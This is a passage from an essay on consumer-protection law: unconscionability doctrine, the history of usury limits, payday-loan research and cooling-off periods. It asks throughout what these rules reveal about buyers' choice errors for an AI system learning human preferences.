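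Epstein offered a theory and did not measure whether stores that used the clause charged less or served poorer customers. Even if they did, that would show only that the clause was good for buyers as a group, and Williams could still have been wrong about what she was risking. Lawmakers in the District of Columbia were not persuaded to leave such contracts alone. Fleming recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Unconscionability as the ‘Law of the Poor’* that they rewrote the statutes to incorporate the courts' decisions.

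### A delivery driver and a 96% loan

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To start work he had to accept a standard contract that sent any dispute to mediation and then arbitration, a private alternative to court, in the Netherlands. Starting that process cost US$14,500 in fees, most of his annual income. The contract did not mention the fees, and he would have had to look up the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce to find them. In 2017 he sued in Ontario, claiming that Uber had broken employment law, and Uber asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration in Amsterdam.

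In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held Uber's arbitration clause unconscionable. Their test requires inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or harms the weaker one. They rejected Uber's argument that the stronger party must have knowingly taken advantage, reasoning that accidental exploitation hurts its victim just as much. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, by contrast, has defended the doctrine as a court's refusal to assist exploitation. On her account, the court need not find that the weaker party chose badly.

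The majority also distinguished two situations that the *Williams* test treats as one. If people are so desperate that they would accept almost any terms, the judges would ask how much the stronger party gained. If people do not understand what they are signing, the judges would ask how far the hidden terms depart from what they could reasonably expect. Labels that recorded this distinction would be much more useful to a value learner, because only people in the second situation have clearly made a choice error.

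The majority placed Heller in the second situation, concluding that no reasonable person who understood the clause would have agreed to it. This is doubtful as a prediction. Heller could not reject the clause and keep the job, and a driver who needed the income and did not expect to sue anyone might have knowingly accepted both. The conclusion is more convincing as a claim about the clause alone, which gave him nothing he could use.

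The California case is harder to explain by borrowers' ignorance. CashCall made unsecured 42-month loans of $2,600 to people with poor credit, at an annual rate of 96% and later 135%. A borrower who made every payment, in equal monthly amounts, would repay roughly $9,100 at the lower rate and $12,400 at the higher. The loans were just above $2,500, the amount at which the state's rate caps stopped applying. The borrowers who sued did not allege that CashCall had hidden the rate or advertised deceptively.

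In *De La Torre v. CashCall, Inc.* (2018), the California Supreme Court answered a federal court's question by holding that an interest rate can make a consumer loan unconscionable. Interest is the price of a loan, and a price can be unconscionable like any other term. But a high rate is not enough by itself. A court must also consider how the parties reached agreement, what other credit was available, and whether the risk of default justified the rate. The judges cited a Wisconsin decision that a 294% rate was unconscionable on the facts of the case, though not in itself. They also cited research by Bhutta and colleagues, who found that many borrowers turned to other expensive credit after states restricted payday loans.

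That finding bears on whether the borrowers had made a mistake. If people who lose access to one costly loan look for another, at least some of them wanted the money at about that price. Others may have understood the rate without realizing how much 42 payments would add up to. The court did not decide which kind of borrower was typical, or whether CashCall's rates were unconscionable. The ruling did not end the case, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

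### How often the defence succeeds

*A Consent Theory of Unconscionability* (DiMatteo and Rich, 2006) analysed 148 published American decisions from 1968–80 and 1991–2003. The party claiming unconscionability won 56 of them, or 38%. The rate rose from 34% in the earlier period to 41% in the later one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The table gives the results for particular kinds of case.

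| Kind of case | Claims | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer made the claim | 98 | 48 (49%) |
| A business made the claim | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| The contract was a standard form | 105 | 45 (43%) |
| The term was conspicuous or the parties had negotiated it | 36 | 8 (22%) |
| A lawyer had helped the party before signing | 8 | 0 |
| The court found an excessive price or undue profit | 22 | 17 (77%) |
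| The party was poor, uneducated or unsophisticated | 26 | 22 (85%) |

Fifteen claims succeeded on unfair terms without any finding of unfair procedure, while only one succeeded on unfair procedure alone. In DiMatteo and Rich's statistical model, which combined the main factors, a grossly one-sided contract multiplied the odds of success by about 94, far more than any other factor. Being a consumer multiplied them by about five.

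DiMatteo and Rich conclude that judges look for genuine consent. The results for lawyers and negotiated terms support this, since people who had advice or bargained over a clause probably know what it contains. The dominance of one-sided terms fits their conclusion less well. Judges seem more often to start from a bad deal and infer that something went wrong, most readily when the person who signed it is poor or uneducated. Leff had warned that judges who protect a whole class of people easily slip into stereotypes about them.

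The figure of 94 also needs some discounting. The researchers took their facts from the judges' opinions, and a judge who has decided to strike out a contract has a reason to call it grossly one-sided. Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out everyone who never sued, including buyers who were content with similar terms.

### Whether judges agree

Success rates do not show whether two judges would decide the same case alike. The best test would be to give many judges identical facts, but individual cases suggest that they might disagree. In CashCall's case, the trial judge first let the claim proceed, then dismissed it after deciding that courts should not set economic policy. The Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged that lower courts had applied the doctrine inconsistently, and its own nine judges gave three different sets of reasons in Heller's case. Justice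 Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller access to justice, and he accused the majority of extending unconscionability without explaining how to apply it. Justice Côté would have upheld the agreement to arbitrate if Uber advanced the fees.

Eight of the nine judges refused to enforce the clause, though they disagreed about the reasons. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), considered that outcome predictable given the fees. Extreme cases may therefore be easy, while moderate ones depend on the judge. Critics of the doctrine see a wider problem. Schmitz (2006), in *Embracing Unconscionability's Safety Net Function*, reports their complaint that its vagueness lets courts second-guess people's choices on subjective grounds.

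Judges do not always decide cases by the rules they state. Many opinions and treatises repeat that a high price alone cannot make a contract unconscionable. Russell, in the *UC Davis Law Review*, documents a series of modern decisions that depended on how bad the deal was, and argues that they undermine this rule. A system trained on the stated rule would predict those decisions incorrectly.

Judges can also get the deal itself wrong. In a New Hampshire case of 1964, a couple agreed to pay $2,568.60 over five years for goods and services priced at $1,759. The court subtracted the salesman's $800 commission, valued the purchase at $959 and held the contract unconscionable. Leff objected that a shop's selling costs are part of any retail price. He then worked out the interest rate, which the court had not done, using a standard approximation for monthly instalments:

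(24 × 810) / (1,759 × 61) = 18.1% a year.

Here 810 is the finance charge in dollars and 61 is the number of payments plus one. Many states allowed rates of about that level.

Under the *Williams* test, a judge compares a contract's terms with prevailing business practice, and so has to decide what counts as normal. Tsuruda (2025) asks whose commercial norms those are and criticises the litigation for overlooking racial inequality. If every store that would give Williams credit used the same clause, it was ordinary business practice in her neighbourhood, and judges applying the test would tend to approve it where buyers had the least choice.

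## Limits on interest rates

The California judges in the CashCall case wanted to know how a borrower came to accept a loan at 96% interest and what other credit she could have found. Those questions are irrelevant under a usury limit, a legal ceiling on the interest a lender may charge, because a loan above the limit is unlawful however well the borrower understood it. A value learner could infer from the statute that paying more is a mistake if lawmakers chose the limit because they thought so, but they have been changing such limits for almost four thousand years, and at times have set them at zero or removed them.

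### Ceilings and bans

The earliest surviving usury law is in the code that King Hammurabi of Babylon compiled in about 1750 BC. According to Ackerman's history *Interest Rates and the Law* (1981), a merchant who charged more than the code allowed lost whatever he had lent. The table gives that limit and some later ones.

| Date | Place | Highest lawful yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1750 BC | Babylon | 20% on silver, 33% on grain |
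| Before 594 BC | Athens | Usually 16–18% |
| From 594 BC | Athens | No limit |
| 443 BC | Rome | 8⅓% |
| 342 BC | Rome | Interest banned, but the ban was soon repealed |
| Middle Ages | Christian Europe | Interest banned, with exceptions |
| 1545 | England | 10% |
| 1547–53, under Edward VI | England | Interest banned again |
| 1571 | England | 10% |
| 1624 | England | 8% |
| 1660 | England | 6% |
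| 1692 | Massachusetts | 6%, down from 8% |
| 1714 | England | 5% |
| 1854 | England | No limit |

Medieval lawmakers were the harshest. In eleventh-century England, a lender who took any interest could lose all his land and goods. But merchants needed credit, and *Prodigals and Projectors* (Rockoff, 2003) describes how theologians found ways to allow it. Thomas Aquinas let a lender claim compensation for an actual loss and, more hesitantly, for the profit he could have made with the money elsewhere. A lender could also charge a penalty for late repayment, which made the ban easy to evade because the two sides could agree on a date that both expected the borrower to miss. During the Reformation, John Calvin argued that the biblical rules on interest did not bind a modern society.

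Colonists brought English limits to America, usually 6% to 8% on loans secured on land, according to Brookings (2016). In eighteenth-century Massachusetts, a lender who broke the limit forfeited the loan as well as the interest. Rockoff finds that states relaxed these laws so much during the nineteenth century that by 1870 the laws hardly restricted commercial lending in normal times. He attributes this to changing ideas and to competition between states for capital. In 1980, 46 states still had ceilings of some kind, but market rates had repeatedly risen above them. Arizona abolished its ceiling that year.

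### Reasons for limiting interest

The oldest objection to lending at interest was that it is wicked. Aristotle argued that money exists to be exchanged and, unlike cattle, does not breed, so making money from money is unnatural. The prophet Ezekiel listed usury with murder and robbery. On this view the lender sins even if the borrower invests the money and grows rich, so the objection does not depend on whether the borrower was unwise.

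Other biblical passages, in Exodus and Leviticus, forbid taking interest from a neighbour in need. Ackerman observes that a man with a hungry family will accept almost any terms. Like the captain of the sinking ship, he makes no mistake in accepting them. Deuteronomy allowed the Israelites to charge interest to foreigners. This exception fits a duty of charity within the tribe better than an attempt to stop borrowers making mistakes, because foreigners could make the same ones.

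In seventeenth-century England, the merchant Josiah Child gave economic reasons for keeping the legal limit on interest low. He thought cheap credit was essential to trade, and that a low limit stopped spendthrift landowners from outbidding merchants for loans. John Locke disagreed with most of this, pointing out that Holland had low rates and no usury laws, but he conceded that a limit might stop idle heirs from wasting their fortunes. Of these reasons, only Locke's concession comes close to a claim that borrowers choose badly by their own standards.

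Economists have since suggested another reason for limiting interest rates, one that doesn't depend on borrowers making mistakes. In *Neither a Borrower nor a Lender Be*, Glaeser and Scheinkman (1998) treat interest limits as a primitive form of social insurance. People tend to borrow after a run of bad luck, so a low ceiling moves wealth from the lucky to the unlucky. People might agree to such a ceiling before knowing which group they would be in. The theory predicts stricter limits where incomes are more unequal, and data from American states give it some support.

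### Smith and Bentham

The English ceiling stood at 5% when Adam Smith defended it in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The government was then borrowing at 3%, and private borrowers with good security at 4% or 4.5%. Smith wanted the ceiling slightly above those rates. If it were below them, borrowers would have to pay lenders extra for the risk of breaking the law. If it were as high as 8% or 10%, he expected most of the money to go to "prodigals and projectors", those who borrow to spend and those with speculative schemes. A sober merchant will pay only part of what he expects to earn with a loan, so he drops out as the rate rises. Under a 5% ceiling, a lender earns almost as much from the merchant as he would dare to charge the prodigal, and his money is much safer.

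Smith was mainly concerned with where the country's capital would do the most good. He did believe that a man who borrows to spend will soon be ruined, but he thought this happened less often than people imagine, because most people look after their own interests.

Eleven years later, Jeremy Bentham replied in *Defence of Usury* (1787). He argued that no adult of sound mind, acting freely and "with his eyes open", should be prevented from borrowing on whatever terms he thinks fit. Customary rates ran from 5% in England to 30% in Constantinople, and he saw no reason to call any of them the proper one. He then discussed the people the laws were supposed to protect.

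A spendthrift who still owns property can offer it as security and borrow at the ordinary rate, so the ceiling doesn't protect him. Once he has nothing left, strangers won't lend to him at any interest rate, and he lives off his friends and shopkeepers who give him goods on credit. A poor man who can avoid an 11% loss by borrowing at 6% is better off with the loan, and the legislator knows nothing of his circumstances. The simple-minded are much more likely to overpay for goods, which have thousands of prices, than for money, which has one well-known price. A borrower who finds he is paying too much can pay off the loan with a cheaper one. If nobody offers him one, Bentham took that as proof that the first rate was not too high.

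Bentham also tried to calculate the harm. A man inherits land worth £3,000 that brings in £100 a year, along with a debt of £1,500. War then pushes the price of land down to £2,000, and the creditor wants either his money or 6% interest, which the law forbids. The heir has to sell. He keeps £500, which grows to £675 after seven years at 5% simple interest. If he could have paid 6%, he would have had £10 a year left from the rent, and after seven years he could have sold the land for £3,000, leaving him with £1,570. (Bentham miscalculated this as £1,070, which weakens his case.) But if land had stayed at £2,000, the heir would have ended up with only £570, and he would have been £105 better off selling at once, as the law forced him to. So whether the 6% loan is a mistake depends on how well he can predict the land market.

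Bentham defended projectors, the people who promoted new ventures, by arguing that every established trade was once somebody's risky project. A lender who can get 5% from a safe business will not sort good projects from bad ones if the law also caps his return on them at 5%, so he will refuse them all. Bentham cited Birmingham, a prosperous town full of new ventures. Rockoff notes that Smith could have answered that Birmingham had prospered under the 5% ceiling.

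Bentham won over the economists. By the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill was dismissing the limits as a religious prejudice. Parliament abolished them in 1854, though it brought back some protection for borrowers around 1900. Even Bentham suggested restraining proven spendthrifts by placing them under a Roman-style interdict, which resembles a guardianship under the capacity rules. His argument against the limits covers only borrowers who understand what they are agreeing to, and he had no data on how many did.

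### What payday borrowers expect

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically after two weeks. The usual charge is $15 per $100, which is 391% a year. In Indiana, a borrower who takes $373, roughly the average, pays a fee of about $53. If she borrows the same amount again every two weeks for eight weeks, she pays about $214 in fees and still has to repay the $373. Critics believe borrowers end up borrowing repeatedly because they expect to repay the debt quickly.

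Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* In early 2019 they surveyed customers at 41 shops of a large lender in Indiana and followed them in a state database that covers all payday lenders. Their main sample is the 1,205 people who passed attention and consistency checks. On average, these borrowers predicted a 70% chance of taking another payday loan within eight weeks. In the control group, 74% did.

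Borrowers with no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average. This fits the assumption that mistakes diminish with practice, although the study compared different people instead of following the same borrowers over time.

Allcott and colleagues also asked 103 academics, regulators and other specialists to guess what borrowers would predict. They told the specialists that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again, and on average the specialists guessed that borrowers would predict 40%. The specialists, many of whom favoured a ban, greatly overestimated how wrong borrowers were.

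People can foresee their own behaviour and still wish to change it, as many smokers do. To measure this, the researchers offered borrowers $100, to be paid later if they took no payday loan for eight weeks, and asked what guaranteed payment they would accept instead. Borrowers thought the offer would cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. For a borrower content with her future choices, such an offer would be worth about $40. She has a 30% chance of collecting the $100 without changing anything, which is worth $30. In another 20% of cases she gives up a loan to get the money. That loan is worth somewhere between nothing and $100 to her, so she gains about $50 on average, which adds $10. Borrowers actually valued the offer at $52. The extra $12 suggests that they wanted help to stop borrowing, and since they also disliked risk, the true value they placed on that help is probably higher.

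The researchers describe this conflict with a standard formula:

U = (value now) + β × (value of all later periods)

A β below 1 means that a borrower gives extra weight to the present. When she plans for next month, she applies the same β to every future week, but when next month comes, she will favour the week she is in over the ones after it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that β averages between 0.74 and 0.83 and that borrowers expect their future selves to have a β between 0.76 and 0.87, so borrowers are almost fully aware of their self-control problem.

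Repayment records alone could not have shown this. The paper cites a result by Heidhues and Strack that a borrower with no self-control problem could produce any pattern of repayment dates, given suitable unseen shocks to her income. This is the ambiguity between planner and reward function again, and asking people what they expected was one way to reduce it.

Those answers have weaknesses. The $100 offer cut borrowing by only about 4 points, while borrowers had predicted 20, and experienced borrowers did no better at predicting its effect. Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap to the offer being unfamiliar, and many people may have forgotten it. If borrowers privately expected only half the effect they reported, the estimate of what they believe their own β to be would fall to 0.54. The sample also included less than a tenth of the people who borrowed on survey days, though it resembled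 the rest in income and loan size.

Other research gives more support to the idea that costly borrowing involves error. In Iceland, Carvalho, Olafsson and Silverman found that people who made poorer decisions in laboratory tasks borrowed more at high interest. Leary and Wang found that some people turn to payday loans because they fail to plan for predictable drops in income. Their mistake came before the loan, which may be the best option left by the time they take it.

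### Effects of caps and bans

A low enough cap on payday loans works as a ban. At Hammurabi's 20% a year, two weeks' interest on $100 comes to 77 cents, which would not cover the cost of running a shop. A study by the accountants Ernst & Young found that lenders' pre-tax profits were under 9% of fees, and that most of the rest went on running costs and unpaid loans. By 2019, eighteen states had effectively banned payday lending.

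Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate how such rules affect borrowers. With loans limited to $500, a typical borrower gets 89% to 96% of the benefit that someone without a self-control problem would get. Banning the loans therefore made borrowers worse off in the model, as did a tighter limit on loan size. Requiring repayment after three loans in a row helped borrowers slightly in the main simulations, because they repaid sooner, as they had wanted to. The same rule hurt them when the researchers assumed that their ability to repay varied a lot from one payday to the next. Indiana has a milder version, a seven-day break after five loans, but the break is shorter than most pay periods and has little effect.

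These results depend on the normative assumption that a borrower's long-run preferences count and her wish for cash on the day does not. The researchers acknowledge that economists dispute this. Giving more weight to the wish for cash would make most regulation look worse. Ninety per cent of the borrowers wanted at least some extra motivation to avoid payday debt, yet they tended to think that a legal limit on repeat borrowing would be bad for them.

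Studies of actual borrowers conflict. Allcott and colleagues list eleven studies from 2010 to 2019 that compare people with more and less access to payday loans, and report that access helped on some outcomes and hurt on others. A ban might, for instance, leave a family with fewer fees but more unpaid bills, and these results don't show which the family would prefer. Bhutta and colleagues found that people switch to other costly credit after a ban. There is little sign that they also save more, since households in states with bans do not hold significantly more cash and similar assets than households elsewhere.

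Older limits had similar effects. Bodenhorn's *Usury Ceilings, Relationships and Bank Lending Behavior* finds that New York's nineteenth-century ceiling made bank credit harder to get, though a long relationship with the bank offset this. In the early twentieth century, state ceilings were so low that nobody could lawfully lend small sums of cash at a profit, while shops could sell goods on instalments with almost no regulation, as Financial History (2019) describes. Bentham had predicted that people who could not borrow money would get goods from tradesmen on worse terms. Ora Lee Williams's stereo contract was the kind of shop credit that the ceilings did not cover.

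Some economists doubt that usury limits have any effect, because lenders can easily evade them. A borrower can sign for a $100 loan at 10% but receive only $85, which makes the true rate about 29%. Rockoff replies that the lender still takes a risk, because the borrower can later plead usury in court and may get out of paying. He concludes that strict ceilings with heavy penalties did change who could borrow.

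### The proposed 10% cap on credit cards

On 21 November 2026, President Trump promised to work with the incoming Democratic Congress to cap US credit card interest rates at 10%, as Sweet (2026) reports in *Trump vows to work with Democrats to cap credit card interest rates*. Trump had proposed a cap in January, but banks opposed it and the Republican Congress did little. Elizabeth Warren, who is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley both support a cap.

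The median card rate is about 22.2%, so a 10% cap would cut the interest on a $1,000 balance from $222 a year to $100. Researchers estimated that Americans would save roughly $100 billion a year and that card companies would remain profitable, perhaps with less generous rewards. Banks say they would have to cancel the cards of poorer and riskier customers. Both predictions could come true, since card companies could drop some customers and still be profitable.

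Neither side's argument depends on cardholders having made a mistake. Trump complained that the card companies "have made a lot", and anyone who pays 22% would rather pay 10%. A customer who loses her card because of the cap might well have preferred to keep it at 22%.

### Why the verdict keeps changing

Some of the changes in the table followed market rates. Smith observed in *Of the Profits of Stock* that the English ceilings came down after market rates had fallen. A 7% loan was lawful in 1640 and unlawful in 1670, though there is no reason to think that borrowers had become worse at judging loans. As labels for which loans are mistakes, the two statutes contradict each other, just as the old and new ages of majority did.

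When Solon abolished the Athenian ceiling on interest rates in 594 BC, he also cancelled debts on land and banned lenders from enslaving people who could not pay. Over the following centuries, ordinary rates in Athens fell to between 6% and 10%, which benefited merchants. But poor households paid far more than the old ceiling had allowed. Small personal loans generally cost 36%, and one surviving record shows a charge of 25% a day.

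Values account for much of the rest. Calvin reinterpreted scripture, and Parliament abolished the usury laws in the same generation that it removed controls on grain and bread. Better knowledge of borrowers played a much smaller part. Smith and Bentham reasoned from how they expected prudent and foolish people to behave. Economists still disagree about whether banning payday loans would make consumers better off. In a panel of leading economists, 33% agreed that it would, 25% disagreed and 37% were uncertain.

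In the Indiana data, error is clearest among borrowers who had taken few recent loans and did not expect to need another. But a cap on interest rates applies equally to every loan, no matter how many the borrower has taken before.

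## Cooling-off periods and how often buyers use them

Unlike an interest cap, a cooling-off period lets the buyer agree to whatever she likes, then gives her a set time to cancel without giving a reason. This should suit a value learner, because the buyer judges her own choice. But very few buyers cancel, and it isn't clear what to conclude about those who don't.

### Origins

American lawmakers took the idea of a cooling-off period from Britain's Hire Purchase Act 1964, according to Sovern. Under hire purchase, a customer pays by instalments and the seller owns the goods until the last payment. The committee that suggested the right to cancel wanted customers to have time to weigh the bargain against their needs and resources, and described them as usually "ignorant and credulous". Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and other states soon followed.

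Congress gave homeowners the right to cancel some loans when it passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. Someone who offers her home as security for a loan, other than a loan to buy it, can cancel until midnight on the third business day. If she does, the lender must refund her money and loses its claim on the house. Many builders have to offer the same right, because state law often gives them a claim on a house they have worked on. The three-day period comes from Representative Cahill's proposal that lenders disclose their terms three days before the deal, which the House agreed to without debate. Negotiators from the two chambers changed this to a right to cancel afterwards and gave no reason in their report.

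The Federal Trade Commission adopted its rule on doorstep sales in October 1972, and the rule took effect in 1974. Sellers must tell buyers in writing that they have three business days to cancel. Sovern finds that American lawmakers chose three days more by feel than from evidence. Connecticut began with one day, and EU law gives online shoppers 14. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* explains that Australians have ten days to cancel a purchase from an uninvited salesperson. Buyers sometimes have to pay to cancel. In the Australian state of Victoria, a dealer could keep $100 or 1% of a used car's price, whichever was greater, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009).

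### What the right is for

Most witnesses at the Commission's 1971 hearings talked about pressure. Christian White, of the Public Interest Research Group, described a magazine salesman in Philadelphia who said he was earning points towards a college scholarship. White refused twice, and each time the man started his pitch over. White signed to get him out of the house, relying on a promise that he could cancel at any time. He tried to cancel as soon as he had read the contract, but the company refused, and its address turned out to be false. Like the woman with the pots and pans, White may have thought it was worth signing to be left alone, but signing was an error by his own standards because he had a false belief about the terms.

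Some supporters of the right to cancel were more worried about impulse buying, which can happen without pressure from a salesman. David Caplovitz, a Columbia professor, told the Senate that buying a trinket on impulse is quite different from taking on several hundred dollars of debt. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) groups cooling-off periods with laws that make people wait before they act. Both kinds of law make the normative assumption that the calmer decision is better.

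A third argument was that a buyer at home in 1970 could not compare prices. If a nearby shop sold the same pans for half as much, her only mistake was about what they should cost. But a UCLA study from the same period found that many poor buyers knew they were paying too much and could not get credit anywhere else. These buyers had made no mistake, and cancelling would only have left them without the goods.

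The right also lets buyers inspect what they have bought, which matters most online. Someone who orders shoes that turn out to pinch has not chosen badly, because she took a sensible risk knowing she could return them. The American rule serves this purpose poorly because sellers tend to withhold the goods until the three-day deadline has passed. In one 1981 survey, 82% of buyers received their goods after the deadline. In the EU, the 14-day period for goods starts at delivery.

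So the pressure and impulse rationales are mostly about choice errors, while the inspection rationale has little to do with them. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that the right has lasted because the experts advising governments found new reasons for it, not because it works. They gradually replaced the older consumer-protection reasons with the argument that it remedies people's biases. A value learner that took its assumptions from the current justification could therefore interpret the same rule differently from one that used the 1971 testimony.

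### How often buyers cancel

The earliest study, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1969, examined Connecticut's one-day period. Of the about 44 dealers who replied, seven said customers had used the right to cancel, and only two of those had seen it happen more than three times. Legal aid lawyers could not recall a client who had asked for advice in time to cancel. The researchers concluded that the law "benefits consumers very little", and they doubted that three days would change much.

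The Commission sponsored two studies of its own rule in 1981. In one, the Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none had used the right to cancel. In the other, Walker Research interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies. The 100 who answered the question about cancellations reported that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

Zero out of 1,400 sounds more striking than it is, because most of those people may have had nothing to cancel. About 31% had bought something at a sales party in the previous year, 16% from a doorstep seller and 12% from someone selling at their workplace. If these groups overlapped completely, there were only about 440 buyers. Suppose each made one purchase and the true cancellation rate was 0.3%. The chance of finding no cancellations at all would be

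0.997⁴⁴⁰ = 27%.

The two results are therefore compatible. The 0.3% figure is also flawed, because 35% of the executives either did not know whether anyone had cancelled or left cancellations to distributors. Among the 47 who reported cancellations, the average company lost 6% of its contracts, and seven lost 20% or more. The overall figure is probably so much lower because some very large companies had few cancellations for their size.

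The executives' answers also suggest that the rule added little to what companies already did. Only 2% thought it had increased cancellations. Of the 53 who knew their company's practice before 1974, 81% said customers could already cancel, usually for longer than three days.

Sovern ran a more recent survey himself in 2010. His assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of these, 155 gave customers a written notice. Thirty-five per cent of the 155 said that buyers never cancel within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% do. Only 3% put the figure at 10% or more.

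Sovern's survey had a response rate of only 10.7%, and the businesses that answered may be unusual. He suspects that a seller who helps a stranger with a survey is less likely to bully customers, and 14 of the 200 respondents volunteered that other firms used high-pressure methods. He could not survey businesses that sold only door to door, because so few were left, and 175 of his respondents were home improvement contractors. Consumer Affairs Victoria found that people rarely cancel building contracts, because the talks before signing are long and anyone with doubts pulls out before the cooling-off period starts. Sovern's figures may therefore understate how many people would cancel a purchase they had made within an hour of meeting the seller.

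The Victorian researchers interviewed 1,500 consumers by telephone and estimated that about 8% had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. This figure can't be compared directly with the much lower American ones because it counts people rather than contracts. If the average person made four purchases in two years that carried the right, 8% of people would correspond to roughly 2% of purchases. Those who cancelled often did so just after signing or just before the deadline. The early cancellations are consistent with the pressure wearing off when the salesman left.

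### Telling buyers aloud

About a third of the sellers in Sovern's survey gave buyers written notice of the right to cancel but never mentioned it aloud. The table compares them with sellers who also told buyers about it.

| Share of buyers who cancelled within three days | Written notice only (51 sellers) | Written and spoken notice (106 sellers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 27% |
| None, or fewer than 1% | 80% | 57% |
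| 1% or more | 20% | 43% |

The difference is statistically significant, but most sellers decided for themselves whether to mention the right to cancel. An easy-going contractor might both mention it and make cancelling easy. One seller said he would probably let people cancel even after the deadline, while another kept quiet about the right because "you may induce a cancellation".

The bottom row is also less certain than the top one, because Sovern counted eleven vague answers, such as "very few", as rates of 1% to 5%. All eleven came from sellers who mentioned the right. If those sellers meant less than 1%, the 43% falls to about 33%, but the gap in the top row stays the same.

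If spoken notice does cause the difference, some buyers who received only a written notice wanted to cancel but didn't. They may not have read the notice, as often happens with written disclosures. Sovern also suggests that hearing about the right from the seller makes backing out feel acceptable. He recommends that lawmakers require spoken notice, though he doubts that it would raise cancellations enough to deter bad sellers.

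### Why returns to shops are different

Shoppers return goods to ordinary retailers far more often. American stores took back 8.8% of sales by value in 2012, and a 2008 report put the rate for online retailers at around 7%. These figures include unwanted gifts and some fraud, and customers have usually seen the goods before returning them.

Returns are also a poor measure of legal cancellations, because shops may accept returns under a voluntary policy as well as under the legal right to withdraw. *Rücksendung ohne Widerruf* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a German case against the clothing chain C&A. Its returns page listed the shop's own conditions, such as that clothes be unworn and have the original label, but did not mention the legal right. That right appeared only in the general terms, alongside a more generous return policy that C&A offered voluntarily. The regional court in Düsseldorf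 ordered C&A to mention the legal right on the page and banned its return fee of €0.99.

Even a genuine withdrawal does not always mean that the purchase was a mistake. A customer who orders a dress in two sizes plans from the start to send one back. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Neuheit im Onlinehandel* reports that a German association of online sellers complains of people who use an expensive coffee machine for a big party and then withdraw from the purchase. Those buyers got what they wanted, as did the dress customer, so a value learner that labelled every return as a mistake would be wrong about both.

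### Why so few buyers cancel

Most buyers may be happy with their purchases. Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that the Commission had tackled a problem that didn't exist, and in the 1981 consumer survey 78% of buyers were very satisfied. If he is right, most of the purchases were sound choices. But people tend to defend decisions they have made. In one experiment Sovern cites, people rated a horse more highly after predicting that it would win. The survey also asked the 28 least satisfied buyers how they had reacted, and most had done nothing. The main reason was that they "weren't that dissatisfied", but 27% said they didn't want to offend the salesperson, which may also be why they bought the goods.

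If buyers don't know they can cancel, their not cancelling doesn't show that they reconsidered the purchase and decided to keep it. But ignorance can't be the only reason buyers don't cancel. In 1981, 43% of those surveyed mentioned the three-day right to cancel without prompting, and 80% of buyers recalled hearing or reading about it before they agreed to buy.

Buyers may also know about the right and never get round to using it. The Michigan Consumer Council gave the 1971 hearings a rare figure on buyers with something to complain about. Of 68 people who had complained to it about doorstep sales, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Some of the others may have found the fault later, but the figure gives a rough idea of how little silence reveals. Suppose that one purchase in ten is a mistake, that one in ten of the mistaken buyers cancels, and that nobody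 else does. Then 1% of purchases end in cancellation, and the share of mistakes among the rest is

0.09 / 0.99 = 9.1%.

A value learner that initially estimated a 10% chance that a purchase was a mistake would still estimate about 9% if the deadline passed without a cancellation. Under the same assumptions, a cancellation would show for certain that the purchase was a mistake.

Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) summarises an experiment at Deakin University in Melbourne that tried to isolate the effect of inertia. One group could change their initial choice by getting in touch, and nobody did. A second group had to get in touch to confirm their choice, and nobody did that either. When the researchers contacted a third group and asked, 30% switched to the alternative.

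If these results hold outside the laboratory, the legal default determines whether a buyer's silence counts as accepting or rejecting a purchase. In 1971 one witness wanted a doorstep sale to count only if the buyer later sent in her approval. A buyer who did nothing would have rejected the pans under that rule, but kept them under the Commission's.

The experiment is weak evidence on its own. The Centre, which campaigns for consumers, commissioned it, and the summary gives no sample size. Calling people to ask whether they are still sure may also make them doubt their decision. Australian direct sellers replied that complaints were rare. In The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016), their representative puts complaints at about four in 10,000 sales, though she also gives a percentage a hundred times lower.

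A harder problem is that buyers may grow attached to what they have bought. Jack Knetsch gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered to swap. Of those given mugs, 89% kept them, and of those given chocolate, 90% kept it. If people had kept only the item they liked better, the two figures would have added up to about 100%. They added up to 179%, which suggests that at least 79% of people would have kept whichever item they received. Other researchers found a similar effect when people held only a coupon for a restaurant, so a buyer might grow attached to pans that are still in a warehouse.

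One could call this a bias that hides the original mistake, or argue that owning the pans has changed what she wants, so that by the third day keeping them is right for her even though buying them was not. Choosing between these readings requires a value judgment about whether her wishes before or after the purchase should count.

Attachment and inertia could even make the right to cancel a cause of mistakes. People underestimate how attached they will become to what they buy, and John Lynch and Gal Zauberman argue that they also overestimate how likely they are to cancel. Someone who buys because she thinks she can always change her mind may therefore be wrong. In Sovern's survey, 31% of the sellers who answered thought the right made customers more willing to buy, and 58% thought it didn't.

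Finally, cancellations could be rare because the rule drove out bad sellers. In that case, buyers did make mistakes under pressure in the 1960s, but today's buyers who keep their goods are mostly content. Several officials told the Commission that complaints had fallen sharply after their states passed cooling-off laws, and a Maryland consumer group had received none since July 1970. Other witnesses saw little effect.

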